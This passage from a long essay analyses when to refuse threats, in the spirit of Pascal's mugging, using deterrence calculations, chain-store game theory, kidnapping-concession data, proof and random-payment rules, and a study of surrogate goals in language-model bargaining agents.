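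It can be hard to tell whether a threatener stands to gain. A stranger who tells you to throw the quarter may have a friend waiting on the pavement below to pick it up. The first commenter noted that hiding the benefit is part of the game between mugger and target, so a target that pays whenever it sees no benefit to the mugger gives muggers a reason to hide one.

### How far deterrence carries

A simple calculation shows how large a threat this argument can justify refusing. Suppose bluffs arrive at a rate of *b* a year, but only if the target pays. Undeterred threats are genuine, and would be made and carried out even against a target known never to pay. They arrive at a rate of *u* a year whether or not the target pays. Meeting any demand costs *c*, and meeting one backed by an undeterred threat prevents a harm *H*.

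A target that always pays loses (*u* + *b*) × *c* a year. One that follows flat refusal loses *u* × *H*. Refusal is therefore cheaper as long as *H* is below:

*c* × (1 + *b*/*u*)

Suppose each demand costs 1 to meet, paying attracts ten bluffs a year, and an undeterred threat arrives once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years, always paying costs 10,001, so refusing is better only if the undeterred threat would do less than 10,001 in harm.

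| Threatened harm | Yearly loss from always paying | Yearly loss from flat refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.001 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 10.001 | 5 |
| 10,001 | 10.001 | 10.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.001 | 1,000 |

The one-shot rule gives the same limit if the target uses the right credence. A target that always pays receives 10.001 threats a year, of which 0.001 are genuine, so each threat has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being genuine. The tipping point *c*/*p* is then 10,001.

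Bluffers stay away from a target known to refuse, so nearly every threat it still receives is genuine. By the one-shot rule, it should then pay to avoid any harm greater than 1. Suppose the target faces threats of 5,000 and keeps updating its credence that a threat is genuine based on the threats it receives. While it has a reputation for paying, most threats are bluffs, so under the rule it should refuse. Once its refusals have driven the bluffers away, it should pay under the same rule, which brings them back. To avoid this cycle, the target has to compare whole policies, counting the bluffs each would attract, including those it no longer receives.

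The limit also depends on whether threateners know the target's policy, so a target that refuses without making this known loses much of the benefit. Bluffers who don't know the policy do no harm, because they won't act when the target refuses. The harm comes from people who would carry out their threats but would never have threatened a target they knew would refuse. Suppose a target that pays receives one such threat a year, and 1 per cent of these threateners would approach a refuser by mistake. A target that always pays now loses 11.001 a year, and one that refuses loses 0.011 × *H*, so the limit falls to about 1,000.

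### Pay once, pay anything

The calculation so far keeps the demand at 1, but a threatener who knows that the target pays has no reason to ask for so little. The commenter who feared becoming a mind-controlled puppet argued that anyone who can extract five dollars can also extract a house or a year of slavery.

With the same figures, when the threatened harm is 1 million, a target that pays faces an expected harm of about 100 per threat, so under the one-shot rule it would meet any demand below that. If threateners all ask for just under 100, it loses about 1,000 a year, the same as its expected loss from flat refusal. For a threatened harm of any size *H*, when each demand equals the expected harm, always paying costs (*u* + *b*) × *p* × *H* a year. Since *p* is *u*/(*u* + *b*), the total is *u* × *H*, which is also the expected yearly loss from refusing. If there are also genuine threats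 that a reputation for refusal would have prevented, paying leaves the target worse off, because it has to buy those off as well.

Against threateners this greedy, refusing is at least as good as paying, however large the threat, provided the target has enough for them to take. If the target can hand over at most 1,000 each time, threateners can't demand more, and paying becomes better than refusing once the threatened harm exceeds about 10 million.

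The forum objection that no ordinary loss compares with 3^^^^3 lives is strong here. Being exploited is an ordinary loss, limited to everything the target could ever be made to give up, so it can't justify refusing a threat whose expected harm is greater than that.

But the commenter had also described a less ordinary loss, that of control over one's later decisions. He imagined being offered a million dollars to let someone else make his next two decisions. He should take the money if the decisions are between pie and cake and between blue trousers and brown, but not if they are whether to launch nuclear missiles and whether to accept the next Pascal's mugging. He pointed out that a target that gives up control of its decisions, or all its money, may fail to meet a later threat that is just as large and genuine.

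This puts the losses on the same scale as the threat, but only for demands that would prevent the target from acting later. Losing five dollars would not prevent someone with plenty more from doing so. The commenter's own rule was to pay only when paying was unlikely to make him a source of profit for many people. That rule would permit paying to deflect a meteor, but it would also permit paying any mugger who seemed unique.

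He also noticed that a target willing to pay an explicit threat would have trouble ignoring an unclear one. Suppose the target receives a garbled message and knows only that it originally had four letters. There is one chance in 456,976 that the letters were PMUG, short for a Pascal's mugging. If the threatened harm is unimaginably large, dividing its probability by half a million makes no practical difference, so the target should send the money anyway. The same reasoning applies to a dropped phone call, or to a colleague's greeting that the target might have misheard. Such a target would pay people who had never threatened it. In the formula this means a very high *b*, which raises the size of threat worth refusing. But the number of people who can send messages limits how high *b* can go.

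### What refusing every threat would require

Refusal is the better policy for threats of every size only if *u* × *H* always stays below the cost of paying, (*u* + *b*) × *c*. This could happen if undeterred threats never occur, so that *u* is zero, or if they become rarer at least in proportion to their size. If paying attracts ten bluffs a year at a cost of 1 each, then for refusal to be better, undeterred threats of a million must occur less often than about once in 100,000 years, and threats of a billion less often than about once in 100 million years. If undeterred threats occur at a fixed rate, however low, refusal is the worse policy beyond some size.

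There is some reason to expect a low rate of undeterred threats. An undeterred threatener must be willing to make a demand even with no hope that the target will meet it, then carry out the harm even though it earns him nothing from this target. He must also be willing to hold back if paid, which rules out someone who simply wants to cause harm.

But refusal might not deter some threateners. A gang might carry out a threat against a known refuser to frighten its other victims. Someone might have set up a device that makes the demand and inflicts the harm automatically. Threats of this kind presumably become rarer as they grow, since fewer people have the means to carry them out, and for a gang with guns this may happen quickly enough to offset the greater harm. Nobody has observed a case involving a being with powers from outside the universe, so there is no data for estimating how quickly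 those threats become rarer. The target must still decide how fast credence should fall with size, but only for threateners whom refusal would not deter.

### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten described a case in which refusing apparently cannot build a reputation for refusing. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each can see what happened to the earlier ones. When a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

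*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses a version with simple payoffs. For example, the store gets 2 if the competitor stays out. If the competitor enters, the store gets 0 by sharing the market and −1 by fighting. The competitor gets 0 by staying out, gains a half if the store shares and loses a half if it fights. A threatener is like a competitor who enters, and the target can pay him (share) or refuse and suffer for it (fight).

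The store will share with the twentieth and last competitor, because it gains nothing by looking tough when no one comes after him. He knows this and enters. The nineteenth can work out that the twentieth will enter whatever happens, so fighting the nineteenth would not deter anyone, and the store will share with him too. The same reasoning works back to the first town, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. Trockel (1986) explains that Selten called this a paradox because it seems plausible that fighting the first few competitors would deter the rest, but the formal analysis does not support it.

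Milgrom and Roberts (1981) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, by this argument, even if the store has fought every competitor so far, the next one should still expect it to share. The argument depends on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the store does best by sharing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The result changes if there is no last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the store always faces another competitor and cares enough about the future, a policy of fighting every entrant can be stable, and all competitors stay out. It is also stable for the store never to fight and for every competitor to enter. A target facing an endless series of threats may therefore be able to sustain a policy of refusal, but only if threateners expect it to refuse, and the theory does not determine whether they will.

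### How a little doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson's model also has a last town, but only the store knows its own payoffs. There is a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs given above.

A strong store always fights, so a store that shares even once reveals that it is weak, and every later competitor will enter. A weak store therefore has a good reason to fight. With the payoffs above, a competitor stays out if the probability that the store is strong is greater than (1/2)^*n*, where *n* is the number of towns left, including the competitor's own. For ten towns, that is 1 in 1,024. So a 1 in 1,000 chance that the store is strong keeps competitors out when more than ten towns remain, because even a weak store would certainly fight them.

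The effect fades towards the end. Suppose competitors start with a one-in-ten belief that the store is strong. They all stay out until three towns are left. Then one enters, and a weak store fights him with probability one third. His total chance of a fight, from either kind of store, is 40 per cent. If the store fights, the next competitor's belief that it is strong rises to one in four, and he is indifferent between entering and staying out. If he enters and the store fights again, the belief rises to one half. In the last town a weak store always shares, because there are no later competitors to deter.

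Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result from a different doubt. Their competitors think there is a small chance that the store fights automatically, whether or not it makes sense to do so. Suppose they put that chance at one in 1,000, and each could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as from entering unopposed. They would then test a store that always fights at most four times, however many towns there are. The limit rises to nine if they put the chance at one in a million, and to 14 at one in a billion. The cost of establishing a reputation is therefore bounded, while the reputation's value increases with the number of times the store can use it.

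For a target facing threats of equal size, this is encouraging. Threateners don't have to be sure that it will refuse, and it doesn't have to like refusing. But the results have conditions attached:

- A single payment destroys the reputation. Kreps and Wilson suggest that this fragility is part of what makes reputation powerful, since it makes giving in so expensive.
- The store must care about the future. With the payoffs above, a weak store that values each town less than a third as much as the one before shares the first time anyone enters.
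- The other side must not have a reputation of its own to protect. When one competitor can enter repeatedly and the store isn't sure how much he minds a fight, both may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first. A mugger who returns every day is more like this competitor than like a stranger passing through.

Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist can get almost any behaviour out of such a model by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough, and game theory does not help with the choice. For example, threateners who suspect that the target secretly likes paying would behave very differently from those who suspect that it likes refusing.

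### When each threat is larger than the last

In the Kreps and Wilson model, every town is worth the same, whereas in a rising sequence of threats, each refusal risks more harm than the last and has fewer later threats to deter. In an example with five threateners, each demands a tenth of the harm they threaten and would carry out the threat if refused. One refusal would deter all later threateners, and one payment would attract all of them.

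| Threat | Threatened harm | Demand | Extra loss from refusing | Later demands avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 11,110 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 11,100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0 |

By refusing the first threat, the target loses 9 and could save over 11,000. By the fourth, the possible saving is barely larger than the loss. Refusing the fifth loses 90,000 and saves nothing later, so a target that cares only about its losses will pay. If the fifth threatener is sure of this, he will make his threat no matter how the target responded to the others. By Selten's argument, the target then has no reason to refuse the earlier threats either.

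A little doubt about whether the target will pay could again keep threateners away, but early refusals do little to increase it. A target that would pay the fifth threat still has good reason to refuse the first, because refusing it means an extra loss of only 9. The fifth threatener therefore learns very little from that refusal about whether the target would accept an extra loss of 90,000. He stays away only if he already thinks there is a good chance that the target would refuse however large the loss. A target that merely dislikes being pushed around may accept a loss of 9 to refuse a threat, but not a loss of 90,000.

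If no threat is certain to be the last, refusing one may still prevent others. Suppose that each demand is twice the one before and that another threat follows 40 per cent of the time. A target that pays can expect later demands to total four times the present one. If one refusal would prevent them all, refusing is better whenever the expected harm is less than five times the demand. This is true for a demand of any size, so the target can go on refusing as long as the demands grow at least as fast as the expected harm.

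If the threatened harm grows but the mugger always asks for five dollars, the later demands that a refusal could prevent add up to about $3.33, given the same 40 per cent chance of another threat. Refusal is then worthwhile only while the expected harm is worth less than about $8.33. A threatener who wants to defeat the incentive argument should therefore raise the threat and keep the demand the same, as Bostrom's mugger did.

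### Letting a small attack pass

The chain-store models suggest that the target should be toughest at the beginning. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, describes conditions in which it is better to wait. In its model, a challenger can make a small attack and follow it with a larger one. Some challengers will make the small attack however the target responds, and only some of these will then stop on their own. The target announces in advance how it will punish each attack, but can secretly go back on this if it accepts a penalty.

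If punishing an attack harms all defenders equally, the best policy never includes punishing the small attack. Committed challengers can't be deterred from making it, but some of them will go no further, so a defender who waits avoids having to punish those. A sufficiently severe punishment for the large attack deters all the other challengers from making even the small one. For example, if a challenger would gain 0.2 from the small attack and 1 from the large one, a punishment of 1.2 is enough. In this case, letting a small attack pass is not a sign of weakness, because the challengers who might have exploited weakness have been deterred from attacking at all.

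When some defenders lose less than others by punishing an attack, a strong defender, meaning one that loses little, can do best by punishing the small attack to show that it is strong. A weak defender lets the small attack pass and then suffers the large one. But deterrence has already partly failed in this situation, because challengers make the small attack to find out which kind of defender they face.

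Levine and Ohanian classify the challengers in several historical conflicts by whether they would have stopped without resistance. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, met little response and did not go on to attack Greece, so they classify it as one that would have stopped. Germany took part of Czechoslovakia and went on to invade Poland. They assigned these labels after the event, but a defender would have had to guess them at the time.

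In the model, a target facing growing threats can give in to a small one and still deter a large one, if threateners believe it will resist the large one. They will believe its announced policy only if the target would lose more by breaking the policy than it expects to lose from the punishment. If the threats keep growing and the loss from breaking the policy does not, the threats eventually become too large for the policy to be believable.

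### What happens after concessions to kidnappers

Kidnapping provides some evidence on how strongly payment attracts threats. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Its statistical model treats kidnappings as random events whose average rate can change abruptly at certain dates. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent.

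These results support the incentive argument but suggest that the incentive is modest. Suppose the largest estimate, 87 per cent, measured the whole difference between always paying and never paying. A country that paid would then face 1.87 kidnappings for every one faced by a country that refused. By the earlier formula, refusing would be the better policy only if the harm from each refusal were less than 1.87 times the cost of each payment. The corresponding figure in the mugger example was 10,001.

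One likely reason is that a kidnapper has to seize someone before he can make his demand, which is difficult and dangerous. A mugger who claims magical powers only has to talk, so a reputation for paying could attract far more of them. Kidnappers may also want hostages for reasons besides ransom, such as publicity, and those reasons remain if the government refuses to pay.

The 87 per cent may also understate the effect of flat refusal, because hardly any government has tried it. The United States has long had a stated policy of making no concessions, but it made them to kidnappers about 23 per cent of the time between 1978 and 2000, and about 11 per cent between 2001 and 2013. Comparing countries that concede more often with countries that concede less often can't show how kidnappers would respond to a country that never conceded. The comparison may also reflect other differences between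 the countries, such as where their citizens travel and which groups operate there.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation and New America, two American research institutes, have questioned whether no-concession policies deter kidnappers. Such a policy can't influence kidnappers who seize whichever foreigner they come across and learn the victim's nationality afterwards. It also has little effect if kidnappers expect the victim's family or employer to pay when the government won't.

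Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. People who are not deterred by the risk of death may still be motivated by ransom, so refusing to pay them could still reduce kidnappings. But the finding suggests that a government that pays ransoms can't make up for it by making kidnapping more dangerous.

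## Which rule to adopt in advance

A reputation for refusing deters only threateners who can predict the refusal, so the target has to settle on a rule before they choose whom to threaten. Deciding early may also improve the decision itself, since a target is likely to judge the odds better at home than in an alley with a mugger waiting for an answer.

### Planning for your own mistakes

Russell examined this second reason in his story about the gang of muggers. Pascal's plan to go on accepting their offers assumes that he will revise his credence perfectly when he sees how the next mugger looks. If he does, then when he meets a pale man with dark eyes, his credence that the man is honest will be the same as the credence he has today that a man who looks like that would be honest. Any offer that would look good then looks good now, so his best plan is to do what he would have done without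 a plan. This reasoning assumes that the plan doesn't affect who turns up, but a deterrent rule does.

Pascal's friend Arnauld warns that Pascal will probably revise his credence badly. A probability of 10^-16 is very hard to tell from one of 10^-19, yet the difference can turn a good bargain into a terrible one.

Pascal tries a simple model. Half of all muggers look honest enough to deserve a credence of 10^-16, and the other half deserve only 10^-20. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is a coin toss between the two figures. Whatever he estimates, the credence he should plan around is the average, about 5 × 10^-17. (Russell prints 5.005 × 10^-17, but the average is 5.0005 × 10^-17, which makes no difference to the argument.)

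Now suppose the mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and then promises just enough happy days to make the deal look worth 1.5 times the wallet. If Pascal estimates 10^-16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average credence, that promise is worth only about 0.75 wallets, so Pascal should plan to refuse it. If he estimates 10^-20, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth over 7,500 wallets at the average credence, so Pascal should plan to accept.

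So Pascal should resist the muggers who strike him as honest and give in to the ones who strike him as dishonest, which he finds bizarre. If his estimate of a mugger's honesty is surprisingly high, it is probably too high, and if it is surprisingly low, it is probably too low. The mugger bases his promise on that estimate, so he promises too little when Pascal overestimates him and far too much when Pascal underestimates him. If Pascal kept his estimate to himself and every mugger made the same promise, Pascal would have no reason to prefer the ones who seem dishonest.

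Pascal objects that someone who knew his estimates were worthless would ignore them and keep the average credence throughout. He would then need no special plan, because he would choose correctly when the time came. Arnauld accepts this for the simple model. But a real person's estimates are partly informative, and deciding how far to trust them is another judgment that Pascal might get wrong.

Arnauld's second model allows for partly informative estimates. It measures credence by the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so 10^-16 becomes −16. Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low, but his errors still inflate his estimates on average, because a tenfold overestimate is further from the true value than a tenfold underestimate. For example, the average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is 3.7 × 10^-15, well above the middle value.

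In Russell's example, the credences that muggers deserve are centred on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. Russell says Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225. Pascal would then refuse an offer that seems to be worth 100 wallets, but not one that seems to be worth 1,000. Russell's figures fit a centre of 10^-20. With the centre he states, an estimate of 10^-12 should rise slightly, to about 2.6 × 10^-12, and the division by 225 applies to an estimate of about 10^-8. With either centre, the plan lowers high estimates and raises low ones.

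The correction is always finite, so a large enough offer can always overcome it. Wider errors or a stronger tendency to overestimate would increase the correction, and the mugger would increase his promise to match.

A series of growing threats can make things worse. In the second model, when Pascal's estimate drops a thousandfold, the credence he should act on drops only about eightfold, because much of the drop in his estimate is probably error. Suppose his estimates fall in exact proportion to the growth of the threats, which would normally protect him. After the correction, his credence falls too slowly, and he gives in to a large enough threat. He can avoid this only if, before he makes any estimate, he expects larger threats to deserve less credence. He still has to decide how much less, which was his original question.

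### Refusing below a size limit

The deterrence calculation seems to support a size limit, which means refusing every threat below some size and giving in to any above it. This rule would discourage petty extortion and still avert a catastrophe.

A size limit works if threateners can't choose how large their threats appear. A kidnapper with one hostage can't easily pass for a kidnapper with ten. But a threatener who can make his threat seem larger just by talking will claim it's above the limit.

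For example, suppose that each payment is still 1 and a target that pays still faces ten bluffs a year, but that there are two kinds of undeterred threat, one of 5,000 and one of a million. Each kind arrives once in a thousand years. The target sets its limit at 10,000.

| Rule | What threateners do | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Bluffers claim anything | 10.002 |
| Flat refusal | Bluffers stay away | 1,005 |
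| Size limit | Bluffers can't claim more than 5,000, so they stay away | 5.001 |
| Size limit | Bluffers claim a million and genuine threateners are truthful | 15.001 |
| Size limit | Everyone claims a million | 10.002 |

The size limit is the best of the three rules when nobody can exaggerate, and it amounts to always paying when everyone exaggerates. It does worst when only the bluffers exaggerate, because the target then pays all the bluffers and refuses a man who truthfully threatens 5,000.

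The target could notice this, because threats below the limit would disappear and many new ones would appear just above it. But if the target raised the limit to 100,000, threats would then cluster just above the new limit. If the target raises the limit every time, it has in effect adopted flat refusal without deciding to.

Keeping the limit secret doesn't help much either. Bostrom's mugger didn't know what promise would be enough for Pascal, so he kept improving his offer until he found out. A threatener can easily find a secret limit the same way, by raising the threat until the target gives in, and can then tell others.

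A limit on the demand is harder to evade, because the target can see what it is handing over. If it never pays more than five dollars, nobody can talk it into giving up a house. But this rule limits only the size of each payment, so a target that will pay five dollars to anyone who describes a large enough threat will receive many demands.

### Asking for proof

The target could instead pay only those who prove that they can carry out the threat. Demanding proof provides evidence, and announcing the demand in advance also changes who bothers to make a threat.

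The rule keeps bluffers away only if faking the proof costs them more than they expect to collect, and it lets genuine threateners through only if proving the threat costs them less than they expect to collect. Suppose the demand is five dollars, an honest proof costs one dollar, and a convincing fake costs fifty. Bluffers give up, and the target pays only people with real power. If a fake costs two dollars instead, bluffers will supply one too, and the target can't use the proof to distinguish them from genuine threateners. If an honest proof costs eight dollars, nobody who wants only the money will provide it, and the target refuses everyone.

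Neither condition depends on the size of the threatened harm. A bluffer who can't afford to fake the proof gains nothing by raising his threat from a thousand deaths to 3^^^^3, so the rule remains effective as threats grow. But it weakens as demands grow, because the fifty-dollar fake becomes profitable once the demand is sixty dollars. The target therefore also needs to refuse any demand larger than the cost of faking the proof it has accepted.

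*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) describes a nearly ideal test. A validator helps run the Ethereum network and puts up a deposit, part of which the network can destroy as a penalty. Someone who steals the validator's private key can trigger that penalty, and may demand a ransom for not doing so. To prove he has the key, he uses it to sign a text he and the victim have agreed on, and the victim checks the signature with the matching public key. Signing takes a real thief almost no effort, a bluffer can't do it, and the test does no harm.

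This proof shows that the thief can trigger the penalty, but if doing so would leave him even slightly worse off, he would do better to walk away once the victim has refused. Even if he would gain from triggering it, in the paper's model he demands as much as the victim is willing to pay, and in practice he is unlikely to know that amount.

Proof of intention is harder to supply than proof of ability. In RAND's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture by the strategist Daniel Ellsberg, the victim has reason to doubt a threat because the threatener usually loses something by carrying it out. To make the threat more credible, the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or seem irrational. Asking for these assurances is risky for the target. A demand for a forfeit,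 for example, can turn an empty threat into a genuine one, because a man who would lose a hundred dollars by backing down has a reason to do harm that he didn't have before. Asking for proof of ability carries less of this danger, provided that the test itself is harmless, which blowing up the moon would not be.

Fakes can also become easier to make after the target has adopted its rule. According to the FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025), criminals who have kidnapped nobody alter photographs from social media and send them to relatives as proof. The pictures often contain mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo, so the senders sometimes use messages that disappear before the family can study them. The FBI recommends agreeing on a family code word beforehand and trying to reach the supposed captive before considering payment.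 A code word works well as a test because only someone holding the captive can ask them for it. Targets are generally safer relying on a test they chose than on evidence the threatener volunteers.

Sometimes the target can't easily check the evidence. Criminals who encrypt a company's files often claim to have copied them too, and threaten to publish the copies. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, point out that the company may not know whether the files were copied, for instance because it set up its monitoring system badly. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (2023), Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues describe attackers who use claims of theft to push up the ransom. The company could ask to see some of the stolen files, but a sample would not prove that the criminals had the rest.

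Demanding proof also has a drawback that flat refusal avoids. When a threatener proves a threat and gets paid, other people with real power learn that they can collect. Suppose both kinds of undeterred threatener in the earlier example can prove their threats, and the prospect of payment attracts one additional genuine extortionist a year. The target loses about 1 a year, compared with about 10 if it always paid. If the rule attracted twenty such people a year, the target would do better to pay everyone, bluffers included, unless always paying attracted the same twenty.

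Offers are easier to handle than threats because the target can ask for delivery first. Pascal could promise to give Bostrom's mugger his wallet after some of the happy days have arrived. A mugger who could grant them could easily wait for ten livres, and a swindler would not want the deal. Pascal would miss out only if the mugger really had the powers and insisted on being paid first.

### When nothing could prove the threat

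Even tearing open the sky would not prove that Yudkowsky's stranger had a simulation full of people to kill. A target that insists on proof must therefore decide how to respond to threats that no one could prove even if they were true.

If the target makes an exception for threats based on powers that can't be proved, every bluffer will claim to have such powers. The exception would make the rule useless, just as exaggeration made the size limit useless. The target therefore has to refuse these threats, which means that demanding proof amounts to flat refusal in the cases that make Pascal's mugging difficult.

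The loss from this can be enormous. If the threat of a million in the earlier example is genuine but unprovable, refusing it leads to an average loss of 1,000 a year, almost the whole loss from flat refusal. A target could instead accept proof of some lesser power, such as turning a lake to gold, which would at least exclude ordinary swindlers. But anyone who could do this could then make any threat he liked, and the target would pay him with only the lake as evidence that he could carry it out.

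If the target demands proof, it less often has to guess whether the threats that refusal won't deter are rare enough to justify refusing. It still has to guess when a threat can't be proved.

### Paying at random

A target can respond differently to threats of the same kind. In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin recommends giving in some of the time, but not often enough to make threats profitable.

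He takes the idea from a story by Yudkowsky about the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide ten dollars, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player considers five dollars each to be fair. If she rejected every offer below five, she would get nothing whenever someone offered her four. If she instead accepts an offer of four slightly less than five times in six, the proposer, who keeps six dollars when she accepts, averages just under five. The proposer would earn more by offering five, and she still gets four dollars most of the time.

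Samin applies the same method to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. If one driver announces that he will never swerve, the other can swerve 97 per cent of the time. The stubborn driver then averages 1.85, less than he would get from the coin toss. The other driver loses about 4 on average, much less than the 100 he would lose by never swerving.

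The rate can be this high because the stubborn driver suffers in the crash. A mugger risks much less. If a threat costs him 1 to make and he demands 5, he profits only if the target pays more than 20 per cent of the time. If he also always carried out refused threats, at a cost of 10 each, the target could pay up to 73 per cent of the time without giving him a profit. But a bluffer never carries out a threat, so his only cost is that of making it.

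The less a threat costs to make, the less often the target can safely pay. If a threat costs a cent and the demand is five dollars, the target can pay at most one time in 500. If threats are free, any chance of payment makes them profitable, so the rule becomes flat refusal. The threatener with the lowest costs sets the limit, so one person with a program that emails threats can force the rate of payment down for everybody.

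Paying at random, like demanding proof, gives threateners no reason to exaggerate the harm, because the safe probability of paying depends on what the threat costs them to make and how much they demand, not on the harm they claim. But a mugger who doubles his demand halves his chance of getting it.

But random payment averts only a fraction of the harm from undeterred threats. In the earlier example, a target that could safely pay 20 per cent of the time would reduce its yearly loss from 1,005 under flat refusal to about 804, still far more than the 10 it would lose by always paying. Paying slightly more often than the safe rate doesn't work as a compromise, because it attracts every bluffer whose costs the expected payment covers and still leaves most genuine threats unpaid.

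A forfeit would let the target pay much more often without making bluffing profitable. Suppose a man who demands five dollars must deposit 95 with someone trustworthy, and loses it if he is refused and then does nothing. A bluffer then profits on average only if the target pays more than 95 per cent of the time. This works only if the person holding the deposit can see whether the harm occurred, which rules out threats to harm people in a simulation. It also has the drawback already described, because the deposit gives him a reason to carry out the threat.

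Commenters on Samin's post pointed out that a mugger who is refused by chance can ask again, which is a serious weakness when threats keep growing. Suppose his first approach costs him 1, each further request costs 0.1, and the target pays 19 per cent of the time. He needs about five requests on average, which cost him about 1.43, and he collects 5. The target can prevent this by making one random choice per threatener and keeping to it, however often he returns or raises the threat. A gang could still send a different member each time, but if each new member costs as much to send as the first, the gang makes no profit.

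In ordinary bargaining the repair is more awkward. Suppose a target that has rejected one unfair offer ignores all later unfair ones but still accepts a fair one. Its opponent can then open by asking for nine dollars out of ten. He gets nine about half the time and five otherwise, for an average of seven. If the target instead refuses to hear any second offer, it will miss honest improvements, such as a better price from a seller who has failed to find another buyer. A mugger's target has less to lose by refusing to listen, because it had nothing to gain from him.

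The target also needs to know roughly what a threatener gives up to make a threat. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about a threatener's gains and losses not to give in. The target could learn something from the number of threats it receives. If that number rises after it starts giving in more often, its new rate is too high to deter at least one threatener. Threateners also need to know the rate, and they can't tell from a single refusal whether the target rolled a die or always refuses. One commenter suggested publishing statistics on past decisions.

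### Which threats the rule should cover

Anyone who adopts a rule of refusing threats needs a way to recognize them. A commenter on Samin's post gave the example of a bank that says it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage. The bank would repossess the houses of people who don't pay even if its warnings had never persuaded anyone, because it wants its money back. Someone who ignored the warning on principle would lose the house without deterring anyone.

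Another commenter pressed the point with the example of a boulder rolling toward a car. The driver should obviously swerve. But if targets make way for boulders, extortionists have a reason to become as much like boulders as they can, by making themselves unable to change course or by sending a messenger with no authority to negotiate. Samin answers that the right response depends on why the boulder is there. A driver should swerve for one that came loose in the rain. If someone pushed it because he expected drivers to swerve and hoped to gain by it, she should respond to the boulder as she would to him.

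This distinction is the right one for deterrence, but it can be hard to apply in time, and a mistake in either direction does serious harm. A pushed boulder also does as much damage as one that fell on its own. The driver who refuses to swerve accepts a crash now so that there will be fewer boulders later, so she needs some assurance that whoever pushed it, or others like him, will notice that she refused.

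Threateners may not adapt to her rule. A third commenter argued that the target and the threatener are in the same position. The target hopes that if it commits to refusing, threateners will leave it alone. A threatener can equally commit to threatening everyone and carrying out every refused threat, in the hope that targets will pay. The argument for refusal doesn't settle which of them will give way. The commenter thought that some circumstances might favour targets, such as an ability to cooperate with one another, and that others might favour threateners. In the deterrence calculation, a threatener who commits in this way makes an undeterred threat. A target should therefore be cautious about assuming that such threats are rare because few people would make them today, since a widespread policy of refusal could give more people a reason to.

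### Making the threatened harm harmless

Under all these rules, the target suffers the harm whenever it refuses a genuine threat. A surrogate goal is meant to remove that harm. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests that an agent could come to care intensely about something otherwise meaningless, such as preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so that people threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. The agent would still lose whatever it conceded, and threateners would have to believe that it cared. Baumann proposes that the agent treat larger spheres as worse, without limit, so that a threatener can raise the stakes without threatening anything else. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could act on such a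 goal. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements against the user's business, and a surrogate threat, such as burning $100 of the threatener's own money. The model was supposed to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had previously given in to the ordinary one. They tried written instructions, further training on examples, and a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and answers the translation without seeing the original. A fourth method added training for the translation step. Further training and the three-step procedure both matched the intended behaviour closely, and instructions alone did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices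 by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for further training. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. The researchers also wrote the threats into the scenarios, so the experiments don't show whether a real threatener would choose to burn the money.

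## Whether the rule can be kept when a very large threat arrives

Suppose a target has good reasons to adopt flat refusal and announces that it will never give in. The rule keeps most threateners away, but one still makes a threat so large that giving in would plainly turn out better than refusing. Refusing can't prevent a threat that has already been made, so it can only protect the target's reputation with later threateners.

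Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to make but not the best to carry out later. For example, a teacher may announce an exam so that the class will study, but once everyone has studied, the teacher would rather cancel it than mark it. Students who expect this won't study. A pledge never to pay has the same weakness, because paying may be better than refusing once a very large threat arrives, and a threatener who expects this won't be deterred.

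### A government's pledge never to negotiate

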